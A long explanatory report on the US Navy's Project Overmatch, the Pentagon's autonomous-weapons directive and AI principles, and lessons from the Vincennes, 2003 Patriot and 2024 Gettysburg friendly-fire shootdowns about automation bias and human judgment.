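# Project Overmatch and the debate over AI, autonomy and human judgment in naval command

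## Project Overmatch: what the Navy has built and what AI does in it

Project Overmatch is the US Navy's programme to connect its ships, aircraft, sensors and weapons and to give commanders software that helps them make decisions. Admiral Michael Gilday, then the Navy's senior officer, started it with a memo dated 1 October 2020. By January 2026 more than 80 ships were deploying with its products, according to a Navy account by Chen (2026), *Anticipating the Future Fight*. The Navy keeps much of the programme secret, and officials have spoken publicly mostly about communications and delivering software quickly. They have said far less about AI, although it was in the plan from the start and is the part that most directly affects how much a commander still decides.

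### Why a scattered fleet needs a shared picture

Warships that sail close together are easy to find, and China has the sensors and anti-ship missiles to exploit that. The Navy's response, which it calls Distributed Maritime Operations, is to spread out its ships and aircraft, some of them uncrewed, and have them fight as one force. Demarest explains in *More Navy ships get Overmatch networking following Carl Vinson tests* (2024) that ships far apart are harder to find and target.

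Ships are harder to coordinate when they are spread out. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship cannot detect a low-flying aircraft beyond the horizon, and the ship best placed to shoot may never have detected the target. If ships don't share what they detect, two captains may fire at the same missile while another gets through. They have to share this information by radio and satellite, and an opponent has every reason to jam those links. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) therefore includes resilient links among the elements of the concept, since the force has to stay connected while the enemy attacks its communications.

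Overmatch counters jamming mainly with what Admiral Lisa Franchetti, Gilday's successor, called a "software-defined network". Software picks the route for each message, so when jamming closes a satellite channel, the message can travel by another path. Demarest reported that Franchetti gave the aim as "decision superiority and lethality at machine speed". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes an observer who complains that interpretations of the concept behind Overmatch vary widely across the Navy and that the concept is too unfocused to guide what the service develops.

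Overmatch is also the Navy's contribution to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon-wide effort to link all the services and allies. Officials argued that future wars may require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the existing process takes days, according to a congressional primer that USNI News republished. They compared the idea to Uber, whose software matches riders with drivers (USNI News, *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, 2022). The military equivalent "would find the optimal platform to attack a given target", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control*.

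The Pentagon has since retreated from the most ambitious version of the plan. A senior Air Force official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the original goal of connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter" now looks unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO's resulting report, *Defense Command and Control* (2025), describes CJADC2 as a way of using data to make and communicate decisions, rather than a system in itself. Much of the work it would replace is clerical. Analysts in operations centres read several screens and retype the data into another system.

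A requirements document of October 2024 nevertheless sets out twelve functions for systems under CJADC2. Some go well beyond clerical work, such as the requirements to track targets persistently and to "generate relevant courses of action and select optimal courses". The list does not show whether Overmatch performs either function. GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for measuring progress, and that it was unclear how much the services' own projects contribute to CJADC2.

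### From one memo to more than 80 ships

Gilday gave the job to Rear Admiral Douglas Small, head of Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR), the organisation in San Diego that develops the Navy's networks. Gilday wrote in the memo, which Defense Daily quoted, that the Navy's future ability to control the sea was "at risk". C4ISRNet's *The US Navy’s Manhattan Project has its leader* (2020) reported that only the Columbia-class ballistic missile submarine ranked above Overmatch among the Navy's priorities.

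When Overmatch began, the Navy already had networks that let ships and aircraft share radar measurements, so that one can fire at a target another has detected. Overmatch was to do this on a much larger scale, as Sherman (2021) reported in *Navy Aims to Fast-Track Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning to Maintain Dominance*. Small spoke then of "connecting everything" and bringing AI and machine learning to everything as well. The Navy planned to deliver a first, minimal version, including AI combat tools, to the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group in 2023.

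The trials Gilday announced in April 2023 took place off California with a different strike group, that of the carrier Carl Vinson. A carrier strike group typically has a carrier and its aircraft, at least one cruiser and a couple of destroyers. Gilday said the work was "on track" but gave no details, according to Demarest (2023), in *Navy tests secret Project Overmatch tech with Carl Vinson strike group*. The Vinson then deployed with the new equipment, and by February 2024 Small had told Defense Daily and other outlets that more strike groups had it. Small also said the Navy was sending updates over the air, as phone makers do.

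In October 2024 the programme signed an agreement with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Each partner may place up to two people in the Overmatch office. The product is a coalition network meant "to close kill-chains and enable long-range fires", according to NAVWAR's *Project Overmatch and Five Eyes Coalition Partners Strengthen Ties* (2025). A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. The partners planned a capstone demonstration for RIMPAC 2026, the large Pacific naval exercise that ended in July. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the organisers expected to complete about 40 experiments of all kinds there.

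The figure of more than 80 ships comes from January 2026. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, put the battle force at 291 ships in Senate testimony supporting the 2027 budget, so Overmatch had reached more than a quarter of it. NAVWAR's *2025 Year in Review* counts 432 Overmatch installations, presumably several to a ship. These figures don't show how much of the programme each ship has. Commander Rebecca Adams, who leads the fielding, describes Overmatch as a process for getting technology to the fleet quickly rather than as equipment, so two ships "with Overmatch" may carry quite different things. Adams also concedes that the speed brings risks, including thin training.

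Marine Corps Colonel Craig Clarkson became programme manager in June 2026. According to *New Program Manager takes over Project Overmatch* (Go, 2026), the programme is to move into a new acquisition office for mission systems and serve as its "Rapid Capability Cell". Clarkson would rather connect existing systems than build new ones, according to *Project Overmatch’s New Boss Brings a Fast-Follower Philosophy to Capability Delivery* (Lyons-Burt, 2026).

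### What the public record shows about AI

The earliest concrete evidence of AI's role in Project Overmatch is a prize competition that gave entrants less than three months to apply AI to "current and future warfighting gaps." BigBear.ai won $75,000 for software that its technology chief told the U.S. Navy assesses courses of action automatically so that sailors can make critical decisions quickly. L3Harris came second and won $25,000. The competition is good evidence of what the Navy was interested in but weak evidence of what is on ships, because winning a prize does not mean the software was installed.

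More is known about a project on maritime awareness, which means knowing what vessels are where. Overmatch and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, began it in mid-2023 to create a database that uncrewed craft could share when communications are poor or absent. Three companies won prototype agreements in January 2024. Ditto's software synchronises data between vehicles, HarperDB's collects and displays it, and Syntiant supplied AI models that run on the craft and that the Navy can retrain. The companies demonstrated the result in government-run tests, the last of them with the Navy's Task Force 59 in Bahrain, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions* (2024). In this project, AI is used at the first step, turning sensor readings into reports of what is at sea.

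In 2025 the programme worked with the software company Palantir to field a version of Maven Smart System, a display that shows vessels around the world with data on each ship's readiness and supplies. Chen (2025) reports in *Commercial Tech Partnerships Drive Unprecedented Progress for Project Overmatch and Navy Capability* that going from concept to fielding took eight weeks. The programme then asked industry for AI that would combine the data in Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters from which fleet commanders direct their forces, and "optimize existing decision support tools". Although only a request, this is the clearest official sign that Overmatch extends to software that helps commanders make decisions.

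After that, the language gets vaguer. Chen reported in January 2026 that the fielding team had worked with 20 ships over the year on capabilities for communications, awareness and "AI-supported warfighting", and had trained 590 sailors on five systems. Chen does not say what the AI supports or how. According to Host (2026) in *5 Key Navy Project Overmatch Updates*, a Navy statement credits the programme with putting AI to work throughout the fleet, but the article gives no more detail.

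The rest is inference, much of it drawn from neighbouring programmes. The Navy is developing decision aids for its Integrated Combat System, which is described in *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’* (Eckstein, 2023). It is also installing a kit that lets ships collect data and retrain AI models at sea (FedTech, *WEST 2026*, 2026). Both are separate from Overmatch, though data could well flow between them. US Central Command told GAO that new data-sharing tools let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day, and the Navy presumably wants something similar. No public document shows that Overmatch software recommends targets aboard a warship today.

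The question stays open because of secrecy. Small explained the full programme to 150 companies in December 2020, but at a classified conference. Most of the planning documents for CJADC2 contain classified elements, and officials have declined to name the ships that received the early versions. The Navy published a budget of $226 million for 2023 and a request of at least $192 million for 2024, then withheld the 2025 figure as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive material that is not classified. Demarest (2024), in *Project Overmatch budget details too sensitive to share, Navy says*, could find no reason for the change, though military leaders generally point to Russian and Chinese monitoring. The Navy has also not published which models it uses, how often they err, or what an officer sees when a model's output is uncertain, and these gaps matter more for the question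 of human judgment.

### A hypothetical contact, step by step

A hypothetical case, which uses assumed figures and describes no real system, shows why those gaps matter. An unknown aircraft flies towards a carrier strike group at 250 metres per second, 100 metres above the sea. It could be an enemy about to attack, a neutral country's jet, or one of the carrier's own fighters returning with a broken transponder, the device that answers identification signals. An uncrewed vessel far ahead of the group detects it 200 km from the carrier. If it is hostile, the commander wants to stop it before it comes within 50 km, where it could launch missiles.

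The aircraft takes 600 seconds to cover those 150 km. An interceptor missile averaging 1,000 metres per second takes 50 seconds to meet it at the 50 km line. That leaves 550 seconds, a little over nine minutes, to launch the missile. The table shows the time left after each step in the sensor-to-shooter chain, which runs from detecting an object to firing on it.

| Step | What software could do | What a person decides | Time left to fire |
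|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick the contact out of the radar noise and label it a fast aircraft | Nothing now; engineers chose the detection threshold earlier | 9 min |
| Transmit | Route the report around a jammed satellite link | Commanders chose beforehand which units may transmit and risk giving away their position | 8 min 40 s |
| Combine | Merge reports from several sensors into one track | A watch officer can separate tracks that look wrongly merged | 8 min 10 s |
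| Identify | Compare speed, height, course and transponder replies with known patterns, and show a score | Officers call the aircraft by radio, check flight schedules and assign an identity | 4 min 10 s |
| Recommend | Rank the options: warn again, send a patrolling fighter to look, jam, fire | The tactical officer chooses what to put to the commander | 4 min |
| Approve | Show the countdown and which weapons are ready | The commander sends the fighter, hears the pilot's report, and decides whether to fire | 2 min |
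| Engage | Calculate the intercept and guide the missile | The commander can call off the shot until launch | None |

The second row shows the case for Overmatch. On its own, a destroyer beside the carrier with an antenna 16 metres above the water would not see this aircraft until it was about 58 km away, some 20 seconds after the last useful moment to fire. The network gives the commander nine minutes, enough time to send a fighter to look before deciding whether to shoot. The fighter starts 66 km from the contact, closes at 550 metres per second and arrives in two minutes. If jamming had delayed the first report by another three minutes, the commander would have had one minute left at the approval step and no time for the fighter to look.

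Software can affect the outcome at several points in this chain. Jamming may have blocked the transponder's reply, or the aircraft may never have sent one. If the screen shows "no reply" in both cases, the officers will read a failed link as suspicious behaviour. The ranking of the options matters even more. Software that ranks them by the chance of stopping the aircraft before 50 km will put firing first. If it gives heavy weight to the risk of killing a friendly pilot, it will put the fighter first. A programmer may have set that weighting a year earlier, and the commander with four minutes left sees only the list. In July 2026, John Babick wrote in *Future Tech*, a series from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), that a destroyer's second-in-command needs sailors who trust the AI enough to use it but still think for themselves.

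In this example the software is a decision-support system, which sorts information or proposes actions to a person, and it never releases a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons mainly addresses such systems. Based on what the Navy has disclosed, Overmatch's AI is decision support. But a commander who accepts the top option on a ranked list after ten seconds has formally approved the shot, even though whoever wrote the ranking may have mostly made the choice between the fighter and the missile.

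## Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's AI principles: what they require of a command network

The rules for a ranked list of options, like the one in that example, depend on whether the software that produces it counts as part of a weapon. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on machine decisions in combat, covers weapons. A command network such as Project Overmatch does not itself fire weapons, so most of what its software does falls outside the directive and under broader rules that don't specify an official who must approve the software.

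Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest update to January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) aimed to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful, and the policy still has that aim. It sets conditions for building and using weapons with autonomous functions. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change" and pointed out that the directive bans no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

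### Three categories of weapon, and the flotilla

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by what an operator still has to do after activating them. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but an operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

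Semi-autonomous weapons may, on their own, find, track and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator controls which targets they engage. A homing missile that a crew fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, although nobody steers it after launch.

The operator may also select a group of targets. The directive requires a "specific target group" to be discrete and gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example. A type of ship does not qualify. An officer can send a semi-autonomous weapon against six particular boats, but a weapon that searches for any boat of the same class is autonomous.

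However, a group of targets may scatter after an officer selects it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt them one by one. The same could happen at sea if six fast boats scattered among fishing vessels. A network like Overmatch might help by tracking each boat separately, but the tracking software would then determine which boats still belonged to the flotilla the officer had selected. The directive sets no figure for how certain that tracking must be.

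### Who approves an autonomous weapon, and which ones skip the review

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

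In the review before development, which covers design and plans, the officials must verify that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Before fielding, the officials need test results from realistic conditions and evidence that trained operators readily understand the controls and that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it does something unintended. If the Navy later makes substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets, the weapon has to go through both reviews again.

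Any of these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. A waiver covers only those reviews, so the requirements for testing and human judgment still apply. The Pentagon must notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

For warships, the exemptions matter more than the waiver. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Neither does an operator-supervised autonomous weapon defending a crewed ship, if it targets "materiel" (equipment rather than people) and intercepts "time-critical or saturation attacks" (those that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers). Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, can engage targets with varying degrees of automation. A ship's weapons fit the exemption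 when they fire automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop them.

The exemption covers "onboard and/or networked defense", so it can apply to weapons on one ship that protect another. That is close to what the Navy wants from a connected fleet. The 2023 revision added a similar exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which Breaking Defense noted would make some armed robots easier to develop. The directive doesn't specify whether an aircraft with a pilot aboard counts as materiel, but refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms.

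The three senior officials do not have to review an exempt weapon, but it must still meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing, operator training and a legal review. Pentagon acquisition rules are also supposed to make its developers document why the exemption applies.

### Human judgment without manual control

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard requires people to help decide "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed". A captain who checks the surrounding waters, finds no civilian traffic and sets a defensive weapon to automatic for an hour has exercised judgment in this sense, even if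 the weapon then fires several times without anyone approving the individual targets.

Officials sometimes describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than its text. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The phrase does not appear in the 2023 text, which defines weapons that need no operator after activation and sets out how to get them approved.

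Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that "appropriate" is too vague. According to Just Security, the US mission had already told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

Directive 3000.09 reasonably lets the required level of human judgment vary with the setting. A missile that appears over the horizon may leave a crew well under a minute, while an aircraft detected 200 km away may leave enough time to send a fighter to look. A rule that demanded the same checks in both cases would either get ships sunk or permit needless shots at aircraft. But a flexible standard can still specify how the checks should vary. The Pentagon could, for instance, require a second source of identification whenever there is time to get one. Just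 Security lists factors that bear on the right level, including the weapon's function, the ways it might fail and the time available, but the directive has no method for weighing them. In practice, the senior officials decide what is appropriate for the weapons they review. For exempt weapons, which include most defensive weapons on ships, the Navy largely applies the standard to itself.

An inspector could check some parts of the standard. The operator's display must make clear which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform. It must also show the system's status and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. An inspector could confirm all of this and still not know whether an officer with two minutes left to decide had weighed the evidence or simply accepted what the screen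 showed.

### The five AI principles and the Responsible AI strategy

The Pentagon's five AI ethical principles, which the secretary of defense adopted on 21 February 2020, cover AI in general, so they apply to decision-support software as well as weapons. The 2023 directive reproduces all five. Their wording is broad, and the Navy has not made public how it applies them to Overmatch, so the naval examples here are illustrations.

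Under the "responsible" principle, people must use appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. If software ranks a commander's options, an identifiable person has to answer for the weighting, even if a contractor wrote it. The "equitable" principle calls for deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. A model that learned to recognise ships mostly from traffic off California might misidentify fishing boats in the Gulf, and the Navy would have to look for such errors before relying on the model there.

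"Traceable" AI has methods and data sources that staff can audit, and the people who work with it understand it well enough for their jobs. On a command network, that would require a record of what the software displayed and which sensors supplied the information. "Reliable" AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests it within those uses throughout its service life. This is hard for a programme that updates software over the air, since each retrained model is in effect a new one. The "governable" principle requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off a system that misbehaves. A crew can safely switch off a bad track-merging tool during a fight only if it can still work from the separate sensor reports.

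The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 was meant to turn these principles into routine work through 64 efforts. The directive requires weapons that use AI to meet the strategy's definition of "robust AI", so that they work in real conditions and withstand spoofing. It also requires officials to turn both the principles and the strategy into "concrete, testable requirements".

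GAO found that 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026 and that the responsible office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The strategy's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other tasks, such as guidance on generative AI, had got in the way. They also acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always follow its guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

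Both the principles and the strategy still appear to be in force. The 2023 directive makes them binding for AI in weapons. In October 2026 GAO recommended that the Pentagon staff the responsible office properly and give the council a formal charter, which it would have had little reason to do if the policy had been abandoned. The fiscal 2026 defence act also requires a new assessment framework for the Pentagon's AI models to cover "compliance with ethical principles". But their future is uncertain. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 order on AI implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints.

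### Where the directive stops along the chain

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Yet its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes tracking, identifying and prioritising targets, which decision-support software might also do. The directive can therefore cover a function in a weapon system but not the same function in separate decision-support software. The table gives a plain reading of the text for each step in the sensor-to-shooter chain, not an official ruling on Overmatch.

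| Step | Software in a separate, unarmed network | The same function inside a weapon system |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Outside, including sensors on unarmed craft | Inside, as acquiring targets |
| Transmit | Outside | Inside, since lost communications count as a cause of weapon failure |
| Combine | Outside | Inside, as tracking targets |
| Identify | Outside | Inside, as identifying targets |
| Recommend | Outside | Inside, as cueing and prioritising targets |
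| Approve | Inside for the person who authorises the weapon, but not for the software that advised it | Inside for both |
| Engage | Inside, because the missile is a weapon | Inside |

The boundary matters most for testing. Software inside a weapon system must go through developmental testing, operational testing with real users under realistic conditions, and further testing when it changes. The directive does not require these tests for Overmatch's software, though other Pentagon rules on acquisition and testing may apply.

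One requirement in the directive applies to the network indirectly. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the reviewing officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in "data inputs" that could contribute to failures. If Overmatch supplied the tracks for such a weapon, a change in how it merged them would be one to look for. Most naval weapons are exempt from this check because they are semi-autonomous or defend a crewed ship.

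The law of war, the rules of engagement and the AI principles are the main constraints on the steps outside the directive. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when a force may fire. Both bind the commander whatever software the ship uses, but they apply mainly to the final decision whether to fire. An error is likely to enter earlier, for example when the software merges two aircraft into one track. Because the law judges commanders largely by the information reasonably available to them, a commander who acts carefully on wrong information may kill the wrong people without breaking the law. Only the AI principles deal directly with how the Navy builds and tests the software that produced the information, and they include no equivalent of the directive's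 two senior reviews.

Overmatch would come under the directive if the Navy let its output fire a weapon without an operator selecting the target, because the network and weapon together would then meet the directive's definition of autonomous. Attacking a flotilla that no person had selected would require both senior reviews. Supervised defence of crewed ships against incoming missiles would probably be exempt from them. The weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as a commander approves each target, however quickly. The directive sets no minimum time for that approval and does not specify what evidence the commander must have seen.

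If the Navy is unsure how to classify a system, it can consult the Pentagon's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members include representatives of the testing and legal offices, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The group gives that advice only when a service requests it.

### The update ordered in June 2026

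President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version had appeared publicly by early December, and the 2023 text remains the latest available. The Pentagon could have issued an update without publicity, but it would then have had to brief the defence committees in Congress within 30 days.

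The memorandum only roughly describes what an update would contain. The new directive must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit a policy under which military AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllable means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. These requirements overlap with the "reliable" and "governable" principles of 2020, but the memorandum has no direct counterpart to "traceable" and does not use the phrase "human judgment". It is therefore unclear whether the directive's central standard will survive. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about possible changes because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he also thought Congress could write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

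Outside experts want the update to deal with software like Overmatch's. Just Security argues that the existing definitions need tightening rather than replacing, and that the Pentagon should clarify where AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action fit. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts Overmatch among several overlapping efforts by the services to link their forces. It contends that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the software that directs them increasingly makes the decision. It goes further than Just Security by proposing to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The paper also urges the military to start experimenting with autonomy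 now, so its proposal is not meant to slow such systems down.

That definition would still not cover a ranked list, because a commander has to approve the shot. But CSIS adds that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This much broader wording would probably cover the ranked list, but it could also cover a program that schedules refuelling for the fighters, and the Pentagon's most senior officials could not review every such program twice.

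## Shootdowns by warships and Patriot batteries: speed, automation bias and escalation

Directive 3000.09 treats a weapon as semi-autonomous when a person selects its targets. In 1988, 2003 and 2024, American crews using highly automated air defences selected an airliner and friendly jets as targets and fired at them. The first two episodes predate Project Overmatch, so any conclusions about it drawn from them are inferences. Investigators identified where the errors entered in all three.

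### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the Airbus, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, draws on tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. These recorded the aircraft's position and altitude second by second, so Fogarty could compare them with what the crew reported.

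| Time (GMT) | Distance | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | A new track with transponder code 6760, a type that airliners and fighters can both send | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 63 km | Same code; 6,160 feet and climbing | The identification supervisor reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter; another sailor put "F-14" on the large screen |
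| 06:51 | 54 km | 7,000 feet and climbing | The ship told its headquarters that it meant to fire at 37 km; an officer called out that this might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in reply |
| 06:52 | 37 km | About 10,000 feet and climbing | Captain Will Rogers held fire |
| 06:53 | 28 km | About 11,000 feet and climbing | Soon afterwards a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
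| 06:54 | 19 km | 12,950 feet and climbing | The ship fired two missiles |

The F-14 report came from a separate readout that queried transponders around a fixed spot, which an operator had to move by hand. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway but did not move the spot for almost 90 seconds. The readout probably picked up a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas instead, partly because the weather carried signals unusually far. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the air-warfare coordinator had a sailor check the flight schedule. The sailor did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai was in a different time zone.

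The false reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the petty officer's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that a fighter is attacking unconsciously distorts evidence that doesn't fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the falling distance and listeners might have mistaken it for the altitude. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. The console directly in front of the officer advising Rogers on air threats showed the correct altitude, but the officer passed on the reports without looking at it, later saying, "I had no reason to doubt them."

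Senior commanders disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. Fogarty believed that Rogers might not have fired on Aegis data alone. This is plausible, because Rogers had already held fire once with the F-14 label on the screen.

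Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It had the right altitude and transponder code, which together should have raised doubts that the aircraft was an F-14 but could not prove that it was civilian. Some later accounts give Aegis too much credit. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this, but the investigation contradicts that account.

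The radar and its computers worked. The crew made the error, and poorly designed controls and screens made that error easier. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 33 km away, judged the same aircraft harmless, and sailors in that ship's control room were shouting that it was a commercial flight. The admiral who approved the shot had no usable live data link and could not check the report of an F-14. A shared picture of the kind Overmatch is meant to provide could have exposed the disagreement, but it could also have put the mistaken F-14 label on every ship's screen.

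### The Patriot deaths of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a US Army Patriot battery's computer wrongly classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to shoot, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found several causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because it lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode. The battery's crew also knew little about other air traffic because their communications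 equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, since the inquiry concluded that the computer would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. Eleven days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing the pilot. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a headquarters, which then also made a mistake.

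Patriot had done its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles, and the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

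That ratio is dangerous because even a computer that rarely errs can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the batteries observed friendly aircraft a million times and the computer mistook one for a missile once in every 100,000 observations. It would raise ten false alarms alongside nine real ones, so more than half its alarms would be wrong, although it classified friendly aircraft correctly 99.999% of the time. A crew who knew only how rarely the computer erred would trust each alarm far too much.

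The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also found that the military's encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can fire automatically under an operator's supervision. Aegis crews activate separate sets of rules, called doctrines. One identifies tracks automatically, another alerts the crew to targets they must engage manually, and a third fires unless someone intervenes. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics complained that training consisted of "rote drills".

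CSET adds that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The directive would count that as human selection of a target, even though the person added almost nothing to the computer's decision. CSET concludes that an organisation's doctrine and training can build automation bias into a technology, and that another organisation can use much the same technology differently. The comparison can't isolate the effect of those choices, because ships and Patriot batteries also face different threats and traffic. CSET's conclusion does fit the Tornado inquiry, which found that a bad classification, training that discouraged doubt and missing communications all contributed to the shootdown.

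### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Super Hornet from its own carrier strike group over the Red Sea, then fired at a second one and missed. The jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, and the cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The two airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. The Navy published its investigation a year later but redacted many of the conclusions.

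Gettysburg's equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The system that queries transponders failed intermittently and sometimes showed stale data. The sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

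Sailors on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they tagged the two jets "unknown". Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice on the radio then called "Stop shooting at us", and a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on a track that the crew had identified as a missile. The officer in charge of the watch still did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

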